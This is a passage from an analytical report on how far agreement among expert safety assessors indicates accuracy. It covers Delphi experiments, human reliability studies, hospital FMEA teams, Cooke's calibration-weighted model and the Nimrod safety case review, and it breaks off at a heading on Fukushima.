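Sackman also doubted that panellists think hard about their answers. When he served on a Delphi panel for Bell Canada, he timed himself and took 65 minutes to answer 207 questions, about 19 seconds each. He recommended that companies and governments drop conventional Delphi until someone had shown experimentally that it was sound. He published the critique as a book, *Delphi Critique*, the following year.

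The comparison with Sherif is unfair to Delphi in one respect, because Sherif's participants had no information to base their judgments on. The RAND students knew something about the questions, and their median answers improved more often than they worsened. Sackman wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results are unreliable. His comparison fits best where the evidence gives the least guidance, which in safety work includes judgments of very low failure rates.

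Sackman and Dalkey also disagreed about whether Delphi works better than a meeting. In one RAND test, two groups of five graduate students answered some questions by discussion and others by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 of 20 questions and the discussion answer on 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In another test, 23 people went through a round of Delphi feedback and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the overall median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The discussion that followed improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. Sackman objected that RAND had put the meetings at a disadvantage by choosing the discussion leaders at random. He also cited an experiment by Farquhar in which groups that met face to face did substantially better than Delphi groups at a complicated software estimate.

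Researchers who reviewed the controlled experiments in 1999 found clearer support for Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than "statistical groups", whose separate answers the experimenters had simply combined, in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and equal in two. The researchers found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured procedures. They also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea in important ways, such as how expert the panellists are and what kind of feedback they get.

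Twelve studies to two is a strong result, although a count of studies doesn't measure how large the gains were. It counters the criticism that Delphi doesn't improve accuracy, but not the criticism that the agreement it produces is specious. In Dalkey's data, the medians improved a little, while agreement increased far more than that improvement could justify, so Delphi may both improve accuracy and produce specious agreement.

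Fergus Bolger, Andrew Stranieri, George Wright and John Yearwood (2011) asked whether Delphi raises accuracy or simply induces consensus. Their panellists forecast the results of Australian rules football matches. Majority opinion had the strongest influence on whether a panellist changed a forecast, even when panellists could read one another's reasons.

### Social influence experiments and the replies

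In 2011, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues published an experiment in Zurich that revived the worry outside the Delphi literature. They put 144 students into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, depending on the question, students saw no other answers, the average of the others' answers, or everyone's individual answers.

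When students saw other people's answers, their estimates drew together, but the group's average didn't get significantly closer to the truth. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the narrowed range, where someone reading the answers would be less likely to look for it. Meanwhile, the students became more confident. This could mislead a regulator, because a panel that behaved the same way would look more certain and united without being more accurate. In theory, the outcome can be worse. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* points out that estimates can converge on very poor answers when people herd towards a wrong one.

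Simon Farrell replied the same year with a reanalysis of the Zurich data. He found that social influence had made the individual students more accurate, even though it hadn't improved their average. Both findings can hold because the individuals' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates. Suppose assessors state a failure rate as a power of ten, and their exponents have a mean that is off by 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Their average squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If they all move to the mean, the variance disappears and the average squared error drops to 0.36. Each assessor is then off by 0.6, which is less than the typical error before, but the mean is no more accurate.

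The individual gains that Farrell found are useful if the assessors will go back to separate offices and each decide about different plants. They don't help a regulator who will act on the panel's combined estimate, because averaging the first-round answers would have been just as accurate.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) showed that the mean can improve too. They had 1,360 people answer estimation questions online, most of them in networks where they could see some of the other participants' answers. In networks where everybody had the same number of contacts, the group's mean became more accurate over the rounds because, as with Dalkey's holdouts, people whose first answers were better revised them less. In networks where one person was visible to everybody, the group's mean moved towards that person's answer. It became more or less accurate depending on whether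 that answer was on the same side of the mean as the true value.

A safety panel with a famous chairman, or with one member from the regulator, probably resembles the network with a central person more than the network of equals. Delphi's anonymity should reduce this effect, but it can't ensure that the people who hold out know more than those who change their minds. For example, an assessor who has approved a dozen similar valves may be the least willing to change their judgment even though it is the most wrong.

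### When exchange helps

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, treat Delphi, expert advice and other forms of consultation as cases of one process, in which somebody states an opinion, receives information and can then revise the opinion. The exchange improves accuracy only if it produces what they call virtuous opinion change, meaning change for the better. In their forecasting experiment, group size had a U-shaped relation to how likely people were to change their minds, but no effect on the amount of virtuous change. A larger panel may therefore lead to more opinion change without more improvement.

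People have a good reason to change their minds when they learn a new fact. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested two changes to the usual feedback, which is the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Telling participants where their own answers ranked in the group did no better than the usual feedback. Adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback increased accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers.

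Sharing reasons helped less in the 1968 experiments. Dalkey asked participants whose second-round answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers to explain them, and he sent a summary of the reasons to the whole group. This didn't improve accuracy more than an ordinary third round without reasons. The participants were students guessing almanac figures, though, and their reasons were probably guesses too, whereas an assessor may be able to support a reason by pointing to a document.

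Rae and Alexander distinguish problems where the right answer is obvious once someone has found it, like a good riddle, from problems where it isn't. A member who solves a riddle can easily persuade the others, but when a group is estimating a celebrity's age, someone with the wrong answer is just as likely to be persuasive. They think risk estimation is not like a riddle, but that discussion may still uncover errors in reasoning and give each expert more information. The danger is that the group settles on the view of the majority or of the most confident member. They advise facilitators to have members share information as well as estimates, make sure minority views are heard, and give everyone time to reflect and revise.

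Assessors can partly check much of what their colleagues know about a safety case. Suppose assessor E said 60 because she had noticed that the testers operated the valve every day, while in service it may sit untouched for months and stick. The other four can check the test schedule and the maintenance plan. If the facilitator had circulated her remark, they would have had a reason to raise their estimates, while E would have had no reason to lower hers. The panel would probably still disagree about how much the sticking matters, since nobody has measured it, but that is the right question to disagree about, and the developer could investigate it by testing a valve that had been left alone.

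### Stopping when the panel agrees

Many Delphi exercises run until the panel reaches consensus, which the organisers define beforehand. A typical rule is that the middle half of the ratings must span no more than two points on a ten-point scale. In the valve example, the facilitator might stop once the highest estimate is no more than twice the lowest. The estimates are much further apart than that after the first round and still too far apart after the second, so the panel does a third.

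If a Delphi exercise can finish only when the panel agrees, panels that disagree are shown the group median again until they agree or the organisers give up. Almost every finished exercise therefore produces a consensus whether or not the claim is true, so the consensus is poor evidence for the claim.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are sound. In the first round, panels agree on 60% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones. After repeated feedback, they agree on 95% of the sound claims and 90% of the unsound ones. These percentages are made up, but the pattern would be the same for any figures that end up close together.

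| When the panel agreed | Sound claims | Unsound claims | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first round, without feedback | 540 | 20 | 3.6% |
| By the end, with as many rounds as needed | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |

Before any panel met, 10% of the claims were unsound. The share is almost two-thirds lower among claims that reviewers agreed on in the first round, but hardly different among claims that they eventually agreed on. A regulator who receives only the final report can't tell whether the reviewers agreed in the first round or only later, so the report should include the first-round answers. Sackman complained that most Delphi investigators left these out.

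Extra rounds may also reduce accuracy. In one of the RAND experiments, the answers were most accurate in the second of four rounds and got worse after that. The experiment was small, and Dalkey couldn't tell whether the extra rounds or the exchange of reasons caused the decline.

The Northwestern researchers who doctored the cost ratings proposed ending the exercise when the distribution of answers stops changing from one round to the next, whatever its shape. If the panel has split into two stable camps, the report describes both. They thought that resistance to the pull of the centre deserved special interest because the pull is so strong. Their rule removes the reward for converging, though not the pull itself. Organisers turn consensus into a requirement, but Dalkey never required unanimity and expected that a significant spread might remain at the end.

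### Keeping the range: the seismic hazard procedure

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and reached very different results for some of the same sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a procedure for such studies, including how to handle disagreement among experts. Its 1997 report concluded that many of the main pitfalls in these studies are procedural rather than technical.

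The procedure separates the role of proponent, who argues for a particular model, from that of evaluator, who weighs all the models, including other people's. In the most elaborate studies, evaluators question the proponents and examine the data in a series of workshops. A technical integrator or facilitator then puts together a probability distribution, and independent peer reviewers follow the whole process. The distribution is meant to represent the centre, body and range of the views that the informed technical community would hold. Later guidance refers instead to technically defensible interpretations.

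The evaluators need only agree that the final distribution fairly represents the range of defensible views, even if they disagree about the best model or the most likely number. An evaluator who prefers an unpopular model can accept a distribution that gives that model a weight of 10% without pretending to have changed his mind.

Under this procedure, an integrator who gave equal weight to the first-round views of the valve's five assessors would report a 20% chance that the valve misses its target and an expected 15.4 failures in 10,000 demands. The Delphi panel reported a median of 5 failures in 10,000 demands and no dissent. The seismic figure is still too low, but it would stop the regulator from accepting, without further work, the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

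Experts' single best guesses also leave out some of their uncertainty. In two of Dalkey's experiments, participants gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. When he combined these into a distribution for the whole group, it was on average three times as wide as the spread of the point estimates. The point estimates had seemed badly biased relative to their spread, and most of that bias disappeared when he used the wider spread instead. Asking for ranges therefore gives a better idea of how wrong the group might be, but Dalkey and Brown found no significant difference in accuracy between ranges and single estimates.

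The seismic procedure takes a lot of time and money, and someone has to decide which views are defensible. Its results are also no easier to check against what happens than those of other methods, since the shaking that matters most for a nuclear plant may come once in ten thousand years or less often. A distribution can contain only the possibilities that somebody raised. If assessor E hadn't noticed the daily tests, all five first-round estimates would have been below 10, and the integrator would have reported a narrow range on the wrong side of the target.

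## Do assessors who agree also get it right?

Nobody will find out soon whether a seismic panel's distribution was right, but some other safety judgements can be checked more quickly. Researchers can count operators' mistakes in a simulator, hospitals record what goes wrong, and an organiser can ask experts questions whose answers only the organiser knows. In these settings researchers can measure both how closely assessors agree and how often they are right.

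### Predicting operators' errors

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability that people will fail at a task, such as finding and isolating a leak in time. Nuclear safety analyses need these estimates because the course of many accidents depends on what the control room crew does. The analyst usually breaks the task into steps, rates conditions such as stress and the time available, and uses a published method to turn the ratings into a probability.

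In the 1990s, the British human factors specialist Barry Kirwan tested three methods then used in Britain, THERP, HEART and JHEDI. Thirty assessors, ten for each method, estimated the error probabilities of thirty tasks for which Kirwan had real data that the assessors hadn't seen. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. For 23 of the thirty assessors, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values.

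The assessors clearly knew something, but estimates this accurate can still differ widely. If operators fail at a task once in 100 attempts, one assessor can say 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000, and both are within a factor of ten of the true rate.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a larger test on a full-scale research simulator of a nuclear control room at Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* gives the overall results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at fifteen actions, and nearly every team used a different method. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance didn't see the predictions.

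The teams' estimates for the same action varied widely, for easy and difficult actions alike, even though the organisers had described the scenarios in detail and defined failure strictly. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of close to "three digits", which presumably means a factor of about a thousand. Many teams also underestimated the probability of failure for the hardest actions.

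Two of the teams, one from a Mexican university and one from the NRC, used versions of a simple method called ASEP. In the scenarios where a tube bursts in a steam generator, both teams assumed that the crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they entered the emergency procedures. In the harder version, the radiation readings that help show which generator is leaking had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the leaking generator as required. The NRC team had put the probability of failure at 2%. If that were right, the chance of seven or more crews failing would be about 4 in a billion. The Mexican team's estimate was also below the range consistent with the simulator results. For another action, which every crew failed, the Mexican team had put the probability of failure at 2.5%.

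The two teams agreed on the assumption that mattered most, that comprehensive procedures would lead most crews to act in much the same way, and they were wrong. According to the NRC, analysts often make this assumption, but the crews at Halden varied a great deal.

A shared convention also produced an error in the opposite direction. In another scenario, the crews lost the water supply to the steam generators and had to cool the reactor by releasing hot coolant while pumping in fresh water. Some crews started this too late to meet the first deadline. Most of the assessment teams used a standard rule under which one failure makes the next more likely, so they predicted that these crews would often miss the second deadline too, the one for preventing damage to the reactor core. Every crew that missed the first deadline met the second. The standard rule took little account of the new information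 the crews had by then or of changes in the plant's condition.

The simulator was a much weaker check on the easy actions. When none of ten crews fails, the NRC's upper bound for the true probability of failure is still 17%, so the results would be consistent with predictions of both 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Results from fourteen crews can show that a team has badly underestimated the chance of failure on a difficult action, but not which of several low estimates is right.

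### Teams that used the same method

Because nearly every team at Halden had its own method, the study couldn't separate disagreement between methods from disagreement between analysts. A follow-up study, run on a training simulator at an American nuclear plant, put two teams on each of four methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) compares nine teams' predictions with the performance of four crews.

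For most actions, teams using the same method gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, which was closer than the researchers might have expected from the Halden results. Agreement was also a good guide to which actions were harder. Every team ranked a simple tube rupture as the easiest, and all three crews that faced it succeeded. Most methods ranked the rest correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest.

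Agreement was a worse guide to the size of the risk. All four crews failed the hardest action, which involved a loss of cooling water, yet many teams had put the probability of failure too low. Four crews are a small sample, but if the true probability were 10%, all four would fail only one time in 10,000. For the easiest action, the teams agreed on the ranking but gave very different probabilities. Liao and colleagues think analysts lack a common view of how often crews fail in good conditions.

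Unlike the teams at Halden, the teams in the US study could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and question the instructors. Liao and colleagues believe that this may have improved the predictions overall, but they attribute some of the underestimates to assumptions based on the interviews. If several teams interview the same instructors, an instructor's overconfidence can affect all of their estimates.

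Knowing earlier results may also have made the teams' predictions more alike. Some analysts had taken part in the Halden study, and most knew its findings. The Mexican team at Halden had already done better on the loss-of-water scenarios after seeing how its predictions for the burst tube had turned out. Growing agreement among these analysts is better evidence of growing accuracy than it would be in a Delphi exercise, where people learn only what their colleagues think, because these analysts learned what the crews had done.

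### Two hospital teams and the incident records

Hospitals borrowed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which the hospital uses to decide what to fix first.

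In 2009, two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 of the 83 different failures (about 20%) were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that their priorities didn't match. The capture-recapture formula would put the total at about 147 failures, about 64 of which neither team had listed.

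Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' work with evidence from the wards. The teams agreed and were right on one point, the main steps from prescribing the drug to monitoring its level in the blood. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists for two weeks saw the same steps.

The trust's incident database gave a less favourable result. Of its 22 relevant reports from three years, 13 described failures that the teams had identified. Of the other nine, two concerned drug charts with the wrong route of administration and seven concerned omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. Although the teams disagreed about most of the failures they listed, both left this one out without discussing it.

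Neither the probability nor the severity scores correlated significantly with the ratings in the database. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur only about once a year. The teams weren't necessarily too pessimistic, because hospital staff don't report every error, and the 22 reports in three years may be a small fraction of what happened. Incident reports can therefore reveal real failures that a team missed, but a lack of reports isn't evidence enough that a team exaggerated a failure.

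The teams' severity scores didn't match the incident reports either. The reports recorded no harm or minor harm, while the teams scored most failures between five and seven out of ten. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have been scoring the worst that could happen, whereas the staff who filed the reports knew what had happened to the patient.

Even if two teams agree on a risk priority number, they may disagree about the risk. A failure with scores of 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192. So does one with 8, 3 and 8, which is rarer but may injure the patient badly. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first number but only 24 to the second. An 8 for severity also isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores only put failures in order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning.

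Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that team members' opinions varied considerably and that different ways of combining their scores gave different priorities. They suggest that teams score by consensus, because this brings differences into the open and members learn from one another. Those are good reasons for a discussion, but the two hospital teams each agreed on a single list, and neither list included the omitted doses.

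*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* tested three newer risk assessment methods, STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three, with no significant differences between methods. STPA identified the most risks, but a longer list may contain more false alarms. Low agreement and low accuracy went together in this study, as one would expect.

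### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In the 1980s, the engineer and mathematician Roger Cooke developed a different approach, known as the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. The organisers collect at least eight or ten of these questions, called calibration or seed questions, from the experts' field. They must already know the answers or expect to know them soon. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

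Each expert gets two scores. The calibration score measures how well the true values fit those percentages. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell into an expert's four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, the mismatch over N questions is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means luck is a very unlikely explanation. Experts get a higher information score when their ranges are narrow compared with the span of everyone's answers. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the model can give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

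Suppose three experts answer ten questions about how often pumps fail in 10,000 demands. The organisers know the answers from maintenance records, and for one pump the answer is 40.

| Expert | Low, middle and high values for this pump | True values in each interval, ten pumps | Calibration score | Information score | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 12 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0.0003 | 0.71 | 0.2% |
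| B | 2, 6, 14 | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 0.0006 | 0.65 | 0.4% |
| C | 4, 25, 150 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 99.3% |

The information scores are for this pump, and for simplicity the example assumes that they are the same on average for all ten. A and B agree closely and are confident, but half of the true failure rates are above their high values. C's ranges are wide and the true values fall where they should, so C gets nearly all the weight. The classical model puts the panel's median for this pump at about 25 failures in 10,000 demands. Equal weights would have put it at about 7, because two of the three experts have similar low estimates.

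In the model, agreement has no effect on the weights. If the pumps had usually failed about 5 times in 10,000 demands, A and B would have received most of the weight, because their ranges were narrow and would have been right.

### Results from 49 panels

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports results from 49 panels since 2006, with 516 experts, on topics including volcanoes, infections, air traffic controllers' errors and airport safety. On a conventional statistical test, only 133 of the experts (26%) gave ranges compatible with good calibration. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

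Most panels had at least one or two experts who passed the test, but on a typical panel of ten, seven or eight would fail. Siding with the majority is therefore an unreliable way to find the good experts, although the average of all the experts' judgments may still be quite good.

An expert who did well on one set of questions might have been lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results, whereas luck would have produced two or three such panels.

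They also set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels, which would happen by chance only about twice in ten million times. But the advantage came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weighting, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A regulator whose main worry is a failure rate far above the panel's range might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

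The weights can also be unstable. One panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions. When the researchers set the weights using different subsets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the weighting method but don't validate any particular set of weights.

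Rae and Alexander summarise a dispute over calibration questions, which have known answers. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that performance on these questions depends largely on skill at expressing uncertainty as probabilities. Someone who knows little about pumps but is good at this could outscore a pump specialist who is more accurate but overconfident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to think that this advantage would carry over to the question the panel was set up to answer. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reflect calibration, not accuracy, and he sees no reason to think that calibration doesn't carry over.

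The results from the 49 panels don't settle whether experts' performance on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them, because both sets of questions in each test came from the same calibration list. Assuming that it carries over is probably safer when the two kinds of question are similar, such as the failure rates of two types of pump. It is harder to defend when the calibration questions concern pumps that fail every few months and the real question concerns a protection system that should fail once in 10,000 demands.

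### Panels that events have scored

Researchers can check forecasts about world events if they wait long enough. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short term. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the study is only modest evidence that expertise helps with some questions and not with others.

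Tetlock and colleagues also describe a mistake that a whole panel could make. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People who average the yearly figures get 1%, and people who add them get 100%. Panellists who agreed on 1% a year and all took the average would also agree on 1% a century, which is far too low. A panel could make the same mistake when converting a yearly failure rate into a figure for the whole life of a plant.

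A forecast's score against actual events depends partly on luck. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain events had happened that didn't. The specialists' advantage grew when the rescoring assumed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it disappeared when the rescoring assumed that there had been a nuclear war.

A more recent example concerns artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, and their median forecast for the best score in 2026 on a coding benchmark, a standard set of test problems, was 14%. An AI system has scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets, though scores on later sets may differ. If 33% stands, at least half of the panel erred in the same direction, forecasting less than half of the actual score. The median alone doesn't show how closely the panel agreed.

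### Planting flaws in a safety case

An organiser can also test safety case reviewers against known answers by taking a case that seems sound, inserting flaws such as a wrong gate in a fault tree or a test report for a different version of the system, and keeping a list. Reviewers then read the case without seeing the list. Some copies should contain no planted flaws, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise score well.

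Suppose an organiser plants twenty flaws and two reviewers work separately.

| | Reviewer B finds it | Reviewer B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A finds it | 10 | 2 |
| Reviewer A misses it | 1 | 7 |

The reviewers agree on 17 of the 20 flaws, and kappa is 0.69, which most researchers would consider good. But seven of those 17 are flaws that neither reviewer found. Without the organiser's list, a manager would see one report with 12 flaws and another with 11, with 10 flaws appearing in both. The capture-recapture formula would estimate a total of 13.2 flaws, and the reviewers found 13 between them, so the review would seem almost complete.

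The list shows how many errors the reviewers share and whether a different kind of reviewer would help. If a third reviewer with a different background found five of the seven flaws the other two missed, that would be a good reason to include such a person on every panel.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind with professional safety case reviewers, but medical journals have tried it with peer reviewers. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average, and 16% found none. At that rate, two reviewers would usually both fail to mention most of the weaknesses, and an editor might take their silence as agreement that those parts of the paper were sound. Safety assessors usually have more time than peer reviewers and can question the developer,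 so the rates may not carry over.

Testing one reviewer thoroughly takes many planted flaws. By the rule used for failure-free demands, a reviewer would have to find about thirty without missing any to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. The flaws also have to resemble real ones. A wrong gate is easy to plant, but it is hard to plant a body of evidence that is slightly too weak to support its claim. Organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, and if they have the same training as the reviewers, both may overlook the same kinds.

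### Answer keys that rest on judgement

Researchers sometimes score experts against answers that are themselves expert opinions. In an experiment on a full-scale nuclear simulator, researchers measured how well operators understood the state of the plant by asking them questions during the trials, and recruited process experts to provide the correct answers. The questions seemed straightforward, but the process experts agreed only moderately, and how much each pair agreed depended on how familiar they were with the experiment. An operator could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with an expert who was wrong.

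A test scored against an unreliable key can also rank a less accurate reviewer above a more accurate one. Suppose the key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong 10% of the time. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the key's, will match it on 86% of the questions. A reviewer who has the same training as the people who wrote the key, and makes exactly the same mistakes, will match it on every question but be right on only 90% of them.

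Close agreement between the people who write the key doesn't remove this problem. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), two analysts separately labelled 59 nuclear events by whether procedures, control room displays or a combination of the two had contributed. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.89, and the analysts discussed the eight events they disagreed on to settle the labels. The researchers present this process as making their data more robust. It shows that another analyst with the same coding manual would probably assign the same labels. But both analysts worked from written accounts, so if whoever wrote an account hadn't noticed a confusing display, neither analyst would have had a reason to label it.

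The Halden study also relied partly on judgement. Few crews failed the easier actions, so its staff ranked the actions by difficulty using recordings and interviews as well as failure counts. The NRC gave these qualitative findings more weight than the numbers. The staff made the ranking without knowing the predictions, so they couldn't adjust it to suit a particular team, but they could still have shared some general assumptions with the analysts.

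### Rae and Alexander's conclusions on expert risk estimates

Rae and Alexander reviewed evidence of this kind, mostly from outside safety engineering, to decide how far to trust expert estimates of major accident risks. In one study they discuss, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people at estimating mortality risks, which underwriters deal with every day. Rae and Alexander report that even this advantage disappears when the answers become known only after the experts have given their estimates. Experts also tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

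They conclude that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that experts estimate these risks better than other people. Some experts may have this skill, but they argue that only past performance can identify them, and accidents are too rare to provide enough of a track record. They call expert risk assessments unfit for use as "truth-engines" that measure risk as an objective quantity.

Kirwan's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong for risks that are fairly common. His assessors estimated how often people make mistakes at particular tasks, and most of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. But Rae and Alexander are writing about major accidents, and nobody has a comparable test for those.

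They still think that consensus among experts in a field about what causes what should play an important part in prediction and planning. Agreement that a valve will stick if nobody moves it for months deserves more trust than agreement that it will stick 4 times in 10,000 demands. They limit this advice to mechanisms that are local and well understood, and the Halden study shows why the limit is necessary. The two ASEP teams also agreed about a mechanism when they assumed that crews who follow the procedures have no more diagnosing to do. Control room behaviour is much less well understood than a sticking valve, and the teams could have tested their assumption by watching a few crews work through the scenario.

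## Systems that reviewers approved and that later failed

In an experiment, the organisers give every assessor the same material and enough time to read it. In ordinary practice, there may be no check that a reviewer has read anything. Investigators of a serious accident often do check, because they can demand the documents and question the people who signed them.

### Who approved the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably escaped into a compartment that should have been dry and ignited on a hot air duct. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined how that safety case was produced. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report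 Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary.

The safety case involved BAE Systems, the manufacturer; a project team in the Ministry of Defence, BAE's customer; and QinetiQ, a defence technology company.

| Body | Its task | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and didn't tell the customer how many |
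| Project team | Manage and accept BAE's work, then settle the remaining hazards | Didn't read BAE's reports carefully, signed them off, and later graded the fire hazard "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | Act as independent adviser | Read none of BAE's reports, and signed them off |

The fire hazard, number H73 on BAE's list, was one of those BAE had left open and unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE's staff gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that they had finished the work, and the project team and QinetiQ believed them.

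These approvals mostly repeated a single judgment. QinetiQ's representatives hadn't read the reports, so they would presumably have signed just as readily if BAE had left every hazard open, provided the presentation sounded complete. Their signature was therefore no evidence that the aircraft was safe. Independent reviewers can miss the same flaw because it is hard to see, but that doesn't explain this case, since anyone who had counted the open hazards in BAE's reports would have known that the work was unfinished.

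The project team did make one judgment of its own, when it graded H73. The trade news site Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said the possibility of an explosion in the dry compartment had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action. So a second body did eventually consider the hazard, but its mistaken grade reassured everyone.

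Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that the fuel that caught fire most likely came from an overflow during refuelling in the air. Engineers had added the permanent equipment for this only in about 1989, so only about half of the 30 years was evidence about the aircraft in that form. In November 2004, while the safety case was still under way, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and he thought this should have been taken as a warning.

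The people best placed to disagree with the Nimrod safety case had no part in its review. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that none of the operators or engineers at the aircraft's home base had helped to draw up the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He also said that the supposedly complete case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

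Later audits wouldn't necessarily have helped. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. He quoted similar evidence from a former railway inspector, who had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors checked whether companies complied with the accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. An auditor who works this way starts from the earlier acceptance and will nearly always agree with it.

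Some reviewers had warned of problems with the Nimrod fleet. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, describes a 1998 study in which an airworthiness team found too few staff, declining experience and pressure to keep up old levels of activity with fewer serviceable aircraft. The team also endorsed the findings of several flight safety surveys from the previous two years. Notes of a meeting about the study record that it was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

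The 1998 team hadn't identified the hot duct, so its report doesn't show that anyone had spotted the fatal flaw. But the ministry's standards for evidence were uneven. When several groups of reviewers agreed that safety was under threat, officials asked for better evidence. Six years later, other officials accepted an assurance of safety without reading the evidence behind it. The project team was also under great pressure in those years, because its parent logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years while the Nimrods were flying in support of two wars.

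### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

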